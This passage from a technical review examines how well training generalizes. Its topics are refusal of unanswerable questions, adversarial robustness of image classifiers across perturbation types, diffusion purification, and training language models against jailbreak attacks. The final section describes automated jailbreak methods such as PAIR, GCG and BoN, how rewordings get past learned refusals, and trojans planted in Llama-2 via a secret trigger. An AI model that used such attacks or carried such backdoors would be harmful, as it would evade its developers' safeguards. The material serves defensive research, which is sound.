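A second project, *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found broader gains after training models on questions with one small error among several true details. If a picture shows a cat and a door frame, the question might ask about a cat and a pillar. Its own benchmark pairs each false question with a true one and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly, so a model cannot raise its score by habitually saying no. On questions about several relations between objects, the training raised InternVL-3.5-14B's score from 47.0% to 71.2%, above that of a 38-billion-parameter version of the model.

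The training questions follow the same four patterns as that benchmark, so the gain there shows transfer to new pictures more than to new kinds of error. Scores on older benchmarks are better evidence. LLaVA-1.6's scores rose on six of eight hallucination benchmarks, by as much as 19 points, and fell by about half a point on the other two. Xiao and colleagues also report that RLAIF-V, an earlier method, raised its base model's score by 22.5 points on one of these benchmarks but lowered it by 2.7 on another. Training on small errors surrounded by true details may transfer better because the model has to check each detail against the picture.

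### The case for a general refusal skill

The strongest early claim for broad transfer concerns text and comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the right ones. They then fine-tuned it to give the right answer followed by "I am sure" if its original answer had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had not. They concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that models can carry over to other tasks.

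They tested this by ranking a model's answers from most to least confident and computing *average precision*, which is high if correct answers come first. They first trained on half of the subject areas in a collection and tested on the other half. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. The gains were large only for the biggest model, LLaMA-13B, at 10 and 13 points. For LLaMA-7B, one score fell by 3.5 points. When they trained on five collections together, the method also did better on a sixth that was left out of training. This is decent evidence of transfer to new subjects, although average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right.

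Their most impressive results are on unanswerable questions, which have false premises (like the one about the sun's eyes), ask about invented concepts, or come from SelfAware. The trained models refused 87–99% of them, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These refusals may not show broad transfer, even though the training data contained no questions of this kind, because a model that refused every question would score 100%, and Zhang and colleagues report no refusal rates for answerable questions written in the same style.

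Two years later, a similar result came from math. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) begins by showing that reinforcement learning for math makes models refuse less often. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess is sometimes rewarded but "I don't know" never is. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

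They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these, for example by deleting a necessary number. About 87% of a checked sample were unanswerable. The model earned the reward on these problems only by saying it didn't know. The next table shows refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions, with and without this change. The factual questions come from SelfAware.

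| Model | Edited math, as in training (%) | Math problems written by people | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 |

Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Scores on answerable math problems mostly dropped by 5 points or less, though they dropped by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

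Some details in the table suggest a simpler explanation. Two models refused unanswerable factual questions more often than the unanswerable math problems they had trained on, which would be odd if they were applying a skill learned on math. The smallest model gives stronger evidence, because its refusals of factual questions doubled even though it learned almost nothing about recognizing unanswerable math. The increase therefore did not come from an ability to notice missing information.

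All the answerable questions in training and testing were math problems, so a model could have learned to answer whatever looks like ordinary math and refuse the rest. No test in the study would have detected this. Running the trained models on the answerable half of SelfAware would largely settle whether it happened, but a model could still use word choice alone to tell that half from the unanswerable one. A stricter test would pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one in nearly the same words.

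### Paying a model to abstain

The reward used by Shi and colleagues depends on whether the question has an answer, so a model gets nothing for admitting that an answerable problem is far beyond its ability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the reward to the model's own success, so nobody has to label which questions are too hard. A correct answer receives 1, a wrong answer receives 0, and "I don't know" receives c, a number between 0 and 1. A model that would be right with probability p gets an average reward of p by answering, so it does best to answer when p is above c and abstain when p is below c.

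In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Early in training a model is usually wrong, so abstaining earns a higher reward on almost every question. Once the model abstains nearly every time, it makes too few real attempts to learn from and keeps abstaining. With c = 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem. In a simpler maze task, training with a value of 0.1 eliminated the safe option, and training with any value from 0.3 up left only the safe option.

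Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each problem:

$$(1-c)\,\log p_{\text{success}} + c\,\log\,(1 - p_{\text{error}})$$

The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so the new objective gives a very low score to a policy that never succeeds, even if it makes no errors. For a problem that the model solves in 20% of its attempts, with c = 0.8, the ternary reward is highest if the model never attempts it. If the model cannot distinguish its correct attempts from its incorrect ones, the new objective is highest when it attempts the problem a quarter of the time. The model therefore keeps making some attempts and can still improve.

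Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math with five values of c, each indicated by a sentence in the prompt. For c = 0.8, the sentence is "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a high-school math competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% at the setting that always attempts an answer to 8.9% at the most cautious setting. Correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points, so almost all the guesses that abstaining replaced had been wrong.

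They then tested the same model on *AbstentionBench* without further training. They measured F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Average F1 over the 20 collections rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general assistant of the same size, scored 0.590.

This shows that instructions learned on math affect behavior in history, medicine and ethics, which is more than most defenses in this field achieve. It is less clear whether the model recognizes which questions are unanswerable. About 45% of the test questions were, so a model that abstained on every question would have a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.62 on the pooled questions. The trained model's 0.677 is an average over collections, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but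 they are close enough to suggest that much of the rise comes from abstaining more often.

The comparison with the assistant is also flawed because Arora and colleagues counted an abstention by their own model only if it replied exactly "I don't know", while a language model judged the assistant's responses. However, some of the scoring works against their model, because *AbstentionBench* treats a difficult but answerable question as one to answer, so a model that correctly doubts its own ability loses points. The effect of the caution sentence also varied between collections, as the differences between the six reasons would suggest.

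### Shared causes or better rewards

Some training seems to transfer widely and some does not, and the more consistent difference between the two is how refusals were tested. The highest refusal rates come from experiments that counted refusals only on unanswerable questions. Where researchers also counted lost correct answers, as with LLaMA-3-8B and the vision-language models, part of the improvement turned out to be general caution. Tying the reward to the model's own success does not by itself explain the difference in transfer. Zhang and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues both chose their refusal examples from the model's own mistakes, but one group reports a general skill and the other a narrow one. Shi and colleagues used a reward that does not depend on what the model can do, and the refusals they trained transferred as widely as those in any other study.

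Shared causes explain some of the remaining transfer. A model has nothing to recall about an invented concept, much as with an obscure person, so training on unassociated errors could well help with invented concepts too. False premises about familiar things fit this explanation less well. A model knows a lot about the sun, for example, and should recall much of it when asked about the sun's eyes.

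The cause of an error also limits how much a reward can help. Suppose LLaMA-3-8B could not distinguish its 1,406 associated errors from its 3,506 correct answers at all. It would be right on 71% of these questions, so with c = 0.5 it would do best to answer them all and keep every error, and with c = 0.8 it would do best to refuse them all and lose every correct answer. No value of c would remove only the errors. The real detectors do somewhat better than chance, so a well-trained model could do somewhat better than this, but a large improvement would need new information. Cheang and colleagues recommend getting it from outside the model, by looking facts up.

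Reasoning might help a model catch some of these errors using what it already knows. The models trained on math work through a problem before they decide whether to answer, and a model that wrote down what it knows about Obama's life might notice that Chicago came later. But the reasoning models tested by Kirichenko and colleagues noticed missing information and answered anyway, so reasoning is not enough without a suitable reward. An experiment could separate these explanations by applying the reward of Arora and colleagues to unassociated errors only, once with reasoning and once without, and then counting how many associated errors and how many correct answers each model refused. If the reasoning model refused many more of the errors than of the correct answers, it would have learned something that LLaMA-3-8B did not learn from refusal tuning.

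## Training image models against many perturbations, or none in particular

If training protects a model mainly against the attack types it includes, the obvious remedy is to include more types. This is fairly easy to try with images because a program can generate each attack automatically. Developers can also avoid listing specific attacks by training against every change that people would barely notice, or by cleaning each image before classifying it. Since any list of attacks will be incomplete, developers may also need to update a model that is already in use.

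### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies for training on n attack types at once. If S_k is the set of changes that type k allows, the "max" strategy minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

and the "avg" strategy minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

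The "max" and "avg" strategies both run every attack on every training image. If the worst noise gives an image a loss of 2.0 and the worst rotation gives 0.5, "max" trains only on the noisy version, while "avg" trains on both, with an average loss of 1.25. "Max" therefore targets union accuracy, and "avg" targets average accuracy across the attack types.

Without a trade-off between attacks, one model could do as well on each attack as a specialist trained only on that attack. Its union accuracy could then be as high as the lowest of the specialists' scores. The second column of the table gives this ideal.

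| Data and attacks | Ideal union (%) | "Avg" | "Max" | "Max", against mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 71.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 91.4 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8 | 49.9 | 52.4 | not tested |

Including an attack in training clearly helps. On CIFAR10, the ℓ∞ specialist had a union accuracy of only 8.7% over noise and rotation, compared with 65.7% for the "max" model. In the first three rows, "max" falls 5 to 8 points short of the ideal, a modest loss for resisting a second attack.

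Some of the shortfall may come from the conflict between features that resist different attacks, but training also misses better solutions. Rotating a CIFAR10 picture leaves black corners, so a program could detect rotated pictures and send them to the rotation specialist, and all others to the noise specialist. This combination would average about 77% over the two attacks. The "avg" model, which is trained for that average, reached 73.0%.

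The result in the last row has a different cause. On MNIST, the models trained on three norms learned the same threshold filters as the model trained only on ℓ∞. These filters masked the gradient from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, so the training loss fell even though the models remained easy to fool. Attacks that don't need gradients cut union accuracy to about 50%. Adding an attack to training helps little if the model can lower its loss by making that attack's search fail.

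### Mixing two trained attacks

The last column of the table gives results for an adversary that combines two attacks on one image. Tramèr and Boneh call this an *affine attack*. It restricts one attack to a fraction β of its usual limit and the other to a fraction 1 − β of its own. With β = 0.5, for example, the adversary can rotate a picture by up to 15 degrees instead of 30, shift it by up to half the usual distance, and add noise up to half the usual limit. The attack tries many random rotations, searches for the worst noise on top of each, and keeps the most damaging result.

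On MNIST, mixing rotation with noise cut the "max" model's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%, although the model had trained on each at full strength. On CIFAR10, the same mixture cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Both results fit the theory for linear classifiers.

A developer could add mixtures to the training, but ten attack types already make 45 pairs. Even without mixtures, the computation needed for "max" and "avg" grows in proportion to the number of types, because each type needs its own search on every image.

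### Choosing the worst step

In the "max" strategy, each attack searches alone, and the strategy compares only the finished results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed making the comparison at every step of a single search. Their *multi steepest descent* (MSD) works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
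2. Make one candidate step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount, the ℓ2 step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and the ℓ1 step moves only a few pixels with large gradients.
3. Bring each candidate back within the limit for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

If δ is the current change and v_p is the step for norm p, the update is

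$$\delta_p = \mathrm{Proj}_{S_p}\left(\delta + v_p(\delta)\right) \text{ for each } p, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y)$$

MSD's search can start with faint noise over the whole picture, then switch to changing a few pixels if that raises the model's loss more. The final change always stays within the limit for at least one norm, so MSD does not train on mixtures that exceed every limit.

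On CIFAR10, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with 34.9% for "avg" and 42.1% for "max". The MSD model on MNIST also had fewer threshold filters, which made it less vulnerable to gradient-free attacks.

The CIFAR10 figures are lower than the 61.1% that Tramèr and Boneh reported because the test was harder. It used three norms instead of two, and its limits were nearly twice as large for ℓ∞ and one and a half times as large for ℓ1. On Tramèr and Boneh's own CIFAR10 test, MSD scored 63.2%, only 2 points more than "max". Stronger attacks also lower the scores. The same MSD model scored 65.2% on MNIST under the earlier set of attacks and 58.4% under a larger set with repeated random starts.

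Maini and colleagues also found MSD much easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings they tried gave MSD a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of settings got "max" above 40%. A poor score for "max" may therefore reflect its settings more than its objective.

### Training on two norms to cover three

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, reduced the cost by leaving out one of the three norms. Their argument is exact for a linear classifier with weights w. An ℓ∞ change of size ε∞ can lower its score by at most ε∞‖w‖₁, an ℓ1 change of size ε₁ by at most ε₁‖w‖∞, and an ℓ2 change of size ε₂ by at most ε₂‖w‖₂. These weights always satisfy

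$$\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert_1\,\lVert w\rVert_\infty$$

So a linear classifier that withstands ℓ1 changes up to ε₁ and ℓ∞ changes up to ε∞ also withstands every ℓ2 change up to √(ε₁ε∞). With pixel values from 0 to 1 and the usual CIFAR10 limits of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, that is about 0.61. This exceeds the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ should cover ℓ2 as well. Neural networks are not linear, but the rule held reasonably well for them. When Croce and Hein varied the two limits while keeping their product fixed, the networks' resistance to ℓ2 attacks hardly changed.

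Their method, E-AT, runs only one attack on each batch of images. It chooses each attack, ℓ1 or ℓ∞, with a probability proportional to the model's recent error under it. If the error is 60% under ℓ1 and 40% under ℓ∞, it uses the ℓ1 attack on about 60% of batches. The table compares E-AT with the other strategies on the same CIFAR10 network. Croce and Hein measured the times while fine-tuning the network and the union accuracies after training it from scratch.

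| Training | Seconds per pass over the data | Union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 151 | 6.3 |
| Random norm for each batch | 161 | 40.4 |
| "Avg" | 479 | 40.1 |
| "Max" | 466 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 306 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 160 | 42.4 |

MSD's 12-point lead over "max" disappears in this comparison, so tuning probably caused much of the original gap. E-AT comes within 2 points of both and takes about as much compute as training on one norm.

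It can also make an existing model robust to more kinds of perturbation. Croce and Hein took a large CIFAR10 network trained against ℓ∞ noise and fine-tuned it for three passes over the data. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single pass raised one network's union accuracy from zero to 21.7%. Once a model resists attacks in one norm, it can evidently learn most of what it needs for the others quickly.

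Training on several norms also gave some protection against other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested their models on eight attacks absent from training, including small patches, artificial fog and snow, and elastic deformation. The E-AT model had a union accuracy of 15.9%, compared with 8.6% for the best model trained on one norm. An adversary who could choose among the eight attacks would still fool the E-AT model on about five images out of six.

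### Multi-norm training in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have brought moderate gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and chooses how to combine them for each image. Its union accuracy over the three norms is 18.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, compared with 15.2% for MSD in the same test. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the two methods scored 39.7% and 35.8%. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports state-of-the-art union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of attack sizes.

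Training against more norms no longer has to take more compute. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws one norm at random for each batch, so adding norms doesn't increase the number of attacks per batch. The disadvantage is that the model trains on each attack less often.

Many robust classifiers still do badly against attacks outside their main norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points lower than their accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ1 attack was consistently the most damaging to models trained on ℓ∞ noise.

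Reported "union" figures also need checking. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of a model's accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A model that scored 40% and 70% would have a "union" of 55%, although its real union accuracy could not exceed 40%.

### Training against changes that people barely notice

*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) replaces the list of attacks with a limit on how different the altered image may look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured this with LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. The network processes both images, and the distance compares its internal activity at every layer. If φ(x) is the list of all these activations, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size, then

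$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

PAT then minimizes the usual worst-case loss, with the distance as the only limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{d(x,\,x') \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

To check whether the distance matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. They used seven kinds of attack at three sizes. The distance computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

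Limiting perturbations by LPIPS distance addresses the weakness of ℓp limits. An ℓ2 limit large enough to include a slight rotation, for example, would also admit noise that ruins the picture. LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that are similarly visible, so a moderate limit can include both slight rotations and faint noise.

The next table shows results on CIFAR10. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the recoloring attack changes colors across the whole picture. PAT used none of the four attacks in training. One version of PAT measured distance with the network being trained, and the other used a fixed AlexNet.

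| Training | No attack (%) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recoloring | Union of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| All four, "max" | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

The AlexNet version averaged 48.5% accuracy over the four unseen attacks. On the 100-class ImageNet test, the version that used its own network averaged 46.4% over five unseen attacks. Its union accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. This is strong transfer for adversarial training. On CIFAR10, PAT matched a model trained on all four attacks and took about a quarter of the time to train.

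Two details make the advantage smaller than it first appears. The AlexNet version has higher union accuracy on CIFAR10, but it is 12 points less accurate than "max" on unaltered images. And Laidlaw and colleagues report that the ℓ2-trained model averages 25.3% on unseen attacks, but that average includes their own perceptual attack, which PAT had trained on and which fooled the ℓ2 model almost every time. On the other three attacks, which neither model had trained on, the AlexNet version of PAT still averages 53.6%, compared with 33.6% for the ℓ2 model.

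More seriously, PAT does not achieve its own goal. The strongest perceptual attack cut the accuracy of the AlexNet version to 9.8% on CIFAR10 and that of the better ImageNet model to 2.4%, using changes within the test's limit. The four familiar attacks make only a small part of the possible barely visible changes, and PAT protects against those far better than against the rest.

PAT also did worse in Croce and Hein's test on eight unseen attacks, with a union accuracy of 8.0%, about half that of E-AT. PAT resisted patches as well as E-AT did, so they do not explain the gap, even though people can see patches and a perceptual limit is not meant to cover them. PAT's lowest score was 13.7% on a JPEG attack, where E-AT scored 38.7%. The PAT model used a different network architecture, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows how much a ranking of "general" defenses depends on which attacks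 the testers choose.

### Removing the perturbation before classification

*Diffusion purification* requires no adversarial training at all. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before an ordinary classifier sees them. Their method, DiffPure, first blends random noise into the incoming image x:

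$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$$

Here z is random noise, and α_t shrinks from 1 toward 0 as the amount of noise t grows. The noise drowns out the adversary's small, carefully chosen pattern. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, filling in details typical of ordinary pictures, and the classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never increases the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, a measure of how easily the two can be told apart. But too much noise erases the object, so the developer has to choose an intermediate amount. The best amount depended on the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.075 for the ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 for the ℓ2 attack and 0.15 for the spatial attack. The method needs no list of attacks for training, but setting the noise well requires some idea of how large the adversary's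 changes will be.

In its first tests on CIFAR10, DiffPure classified 70.6% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra data. In a test on unseen attacks, DiffPure used a single noise setting and scored 70.0% under ℓ∞, 70.9% under ℓ2 and 55.0% under the spatial attack, while ordinary ℓ∞ training scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%. Nie and colleagues noted that the method was too slow for real-time use and could not defend against changes in color.

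These figures depend on how well the attack can search through the purification. A gradient-based attacker has to trace each pixel's effect through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the *adjoint method*, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The result is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate. *DiffAttack* (2023), which presents an attack designed for these defenses, adds that gradients can vanish or explode over so many steps, and that the randomness of purification also makes the search harder.

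Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a simpler way to attack. They approximated the purification with fewer denoising steps so they could compute the gradient directly, and averaged it over 20 random runs. The attack then took 200 PGD steps against the real defense. The table shows its effect on CIFAR10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit. GDMP is another diffusion-based method, and DISCO cleans images without a diffusion model.

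| Defense | Accuracy under the earlier attack (%) | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |

Under the stronger attack, DiffPure was much less robust than the adversarially trained models it had seemed to beat. As with the threshold filters on MNIST, much of its apparent robustness came from a search that could not find the most effective perturbations. An attack that knows nothing about the training method can still fail for this reason, so training a defense without any particular attack is not evidence that it protects broadly.

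Purification still helped against some attacks. Under ℓ2 noise of size 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy was 79.5% with the stronger attack and 81.7% with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. But the earlier test on unseen attacks used ℓ2 noise twice as large, and Lee and Kim's comparison does not include the spatial attack. Their comparison therefore does not confirm the two results that had looked most like broad transfer.

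### Updating a defense when a new attack appears

If no training covers every attack, a developer will sometimes have to repair a model after someone finds a new attack. *Position* (2024) argues that research should treat this as part of the problem and value defenses that developers can update quickly. The model may do worse on a new attack for a limited time, but it should then resist that attack and all earlier ones.

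Fine-tuning on a new attack alone does not preserve a model's robustness to earlier ones. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned their large ℓ∞-trained network only on ℓ1 attacks, its accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2% under ℓ1 attack but fell from 65.6% to 33.9% under ℓ∞ attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports the same problem in a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ2, spatial, ℓ∞ and recoloring attacks, in that order. Training on the spatial attack cut the model's accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. Training on the ℓ∞ attack then restored the ℓ2 accuracy but cut accuracy under the spatial attack from 54.5% to 11.2%.

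The paper proposes a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's scores for the classes. Let h(x) be these scores and D_k(x) the greatest distance that attack k can move them:

$$D_k(x) = \max_{x' \in S_k(x)} \lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert_2$$

A theorem in the paper bounds the difference between a model's losses under two attacks by a constant times the average of D₁(x) + D₂(x), plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. Making the model's scores change less under either attack lowers the bound. But training can directly lower only the part for a known attack, so the theorem gives a reason to expect robustness to transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

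With the penalty, training on the spatial attack reduced ℓ2 accuracy by about 8 points instead of 24. The next table shows the models after all four attacks had appeared. Two of the update methods also keep training on earlier attacks. One draws a known attack for each batch, favoring those that cause more errors, and the other uses the worst known attack for each image.

| Attacks used in each update | Spatial (%) | ℓ∞ | Union of four | Hours for the last update |
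|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 3.9 | 29.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 25.8 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| One known attack per batch | 44.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 58.5 | 36.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| Worst known attack per image | 57.5 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 8.5 |

A model stays robust to earlier attacks mainly when it continues to train on them. The penalty helps but cannot replace that training, and its main benefit is faster updates. Training without the penalty on the worst known attack for each image gives slightly higher union accuracy in almost the same total time, about 27 hours. But the penalized model spends more of that time on initial training, before any new attack appears, and its last update takes less than half as long.

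Training from scratch on all four attacks with the "max" strategy took 61 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.4%, so updating scores only a few points lower. Training from scratch did better than updating on the paper's two other image collections. A developer could reasonably update the model quickly to close the immediate gap, then retrain it from scratch later.

The penalty also seemed to help against an attack the model had not yet trained on. A model trained only on ℓ2 attacks had 2.1% accuracy on the spatial attack without the penalty and 48.2% with it. Such a large gain needs a stronger test, because the spatial and recoloring results come from a single 20-step search, while the ℓp results come from AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. Maini and colleagues mention logit pairing, an earlier method that also pushes a model's scores for related images together, among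 defenses whose first results did not hold up under stronger attacks.

Across a wider set of twelve attacks, a penalty half as strong raised the ℓ2-trained model's union accuracy from 0.1% to 5.9%. No variant in that test exceeded 9%, including those that used random noise instead of an attack. These variants give a developer a better starting point for the next update, but until then an adversary who can choose any attack would still defeat the model on more than nine images out of ten.

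## Training language models against wider sets of adversarial prompts

No program can list every way to phrase a request, so developers who train a language model to refuse harmful requests work from a sample of prompts. The model learns to refuse prompts like those in the sample, but may still comply when someone rewords or translates the same request. Researchers have tried several ways of widening the sample. They usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so lower is better.

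### Why a simple rewording can get past a refusal

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a model may refuse an elaborate prompt found by a computer search but comply with a plain translation of the request. They explain this with two averages. Let ℓ_rob(x, y; θ) be the worst loss that small changes around a prompt x can cause, where y is the response. Developers want this loss to be low on average over q, the distribution of prompts and responses in real language, but they can only lower it on their own data set D:

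$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\right] \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

A stronger attack during training finds more damaging changes to each training prompt in D, but it doesn't cover prompts far from all of them. If a developer trains on 100 requests with one wording each, even a perfect search around those wordings may never reach a translation of the same requests into another language.

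Safety training also seems to have more effect on when a model uses its abilities than on what it can do. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, cite earlier work that likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay largely intact. A model trained this way can still write the harmful answer, so any prompt that does not trigger the learned refusal may produce it.

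The automated attacks in this research produce very different text. PAIR, TAP and PAP use a language model to write fluent prompts. GCG uses the target model's gradients and often produces text that makes no sense to a person. BoN tries many random variations of a prompt. A defense can work well against fluent prompts but badly against GCG, or the reverse.

### Perturbing activations instead of words

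Casper and colleagues proposed *latent adversarial training* (LAT) as a defense that needs no examples of the attack. It splits the model into two parts. The first part, f, turns the input into *activations*, the numbers that pass between layers, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. The adversary changes the activations instead of the input:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

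Many different prompts may lead to similar activations, so one perturbation of the activations can represent many prompts that nobody has written. Searching activations is also easier than searching text, because activations can change by small amounts while text changes by whole words.

No real input could produce some of these activations, so the adversary in training is in some ways stronger than a real one. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compares this with designing a building for five times its maximum load. The comparison is only partly apt, because extra weight pushes on a building in the same direction as ordinary weight, while a perturbation may change the activations in ways that no prompt does and miss changes that a prompt can cause.

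The first experiments with latent adversarial training (LAT) used images and text but no prompts that bypass refusals. On ImageNet, Casper and colleagues tested classifiers against 18 attack types absent from training. Measured by the area under the curve of best results, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. Most models trained on pixel attacks became less robust to the held-out attacks than they were before training. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage on adversarial passages written by people was only 1.1%.

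LAT can also do harm. Casper and colleagues planted *trojans* in Llama-2-7B-chat by training it to give a set response to a secret trigger. They then fine-tuned it on harmless text, and with some settings, both LAT and ordinary adversarial training entrenched the trojans further. LAT's results depended heavily on which layer the adversary could change, and there is no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

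Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted the method to refusals. Their adversary doesn't just raise the loss but pushes the activations toward a specific harmful response ỹ:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

Training then makes the model more likely to refuse under that perturbation. The data consist of plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, plus ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. The data include no adversarial prompts, so the model was not trained on any type of attack in the next table. MMLU is a general knowledge exam.

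| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PAIR succeeds (%) | GCG succeeds | Average of five attacks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9 | 19.7 | 21.8 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training on plain requests | 14.3 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 63.9 |
| The same, with perturbations | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 61.3 |

Refusal training on plain requests accounts for most of the fall in the average, although it made PAIR more successful. Adding the perturbations then removed about two thirds of the remaining successes but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The last row combines perturbations of the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word at the model's input) and of deeper layers, so it doesn't show how much LAT contributes by itself.

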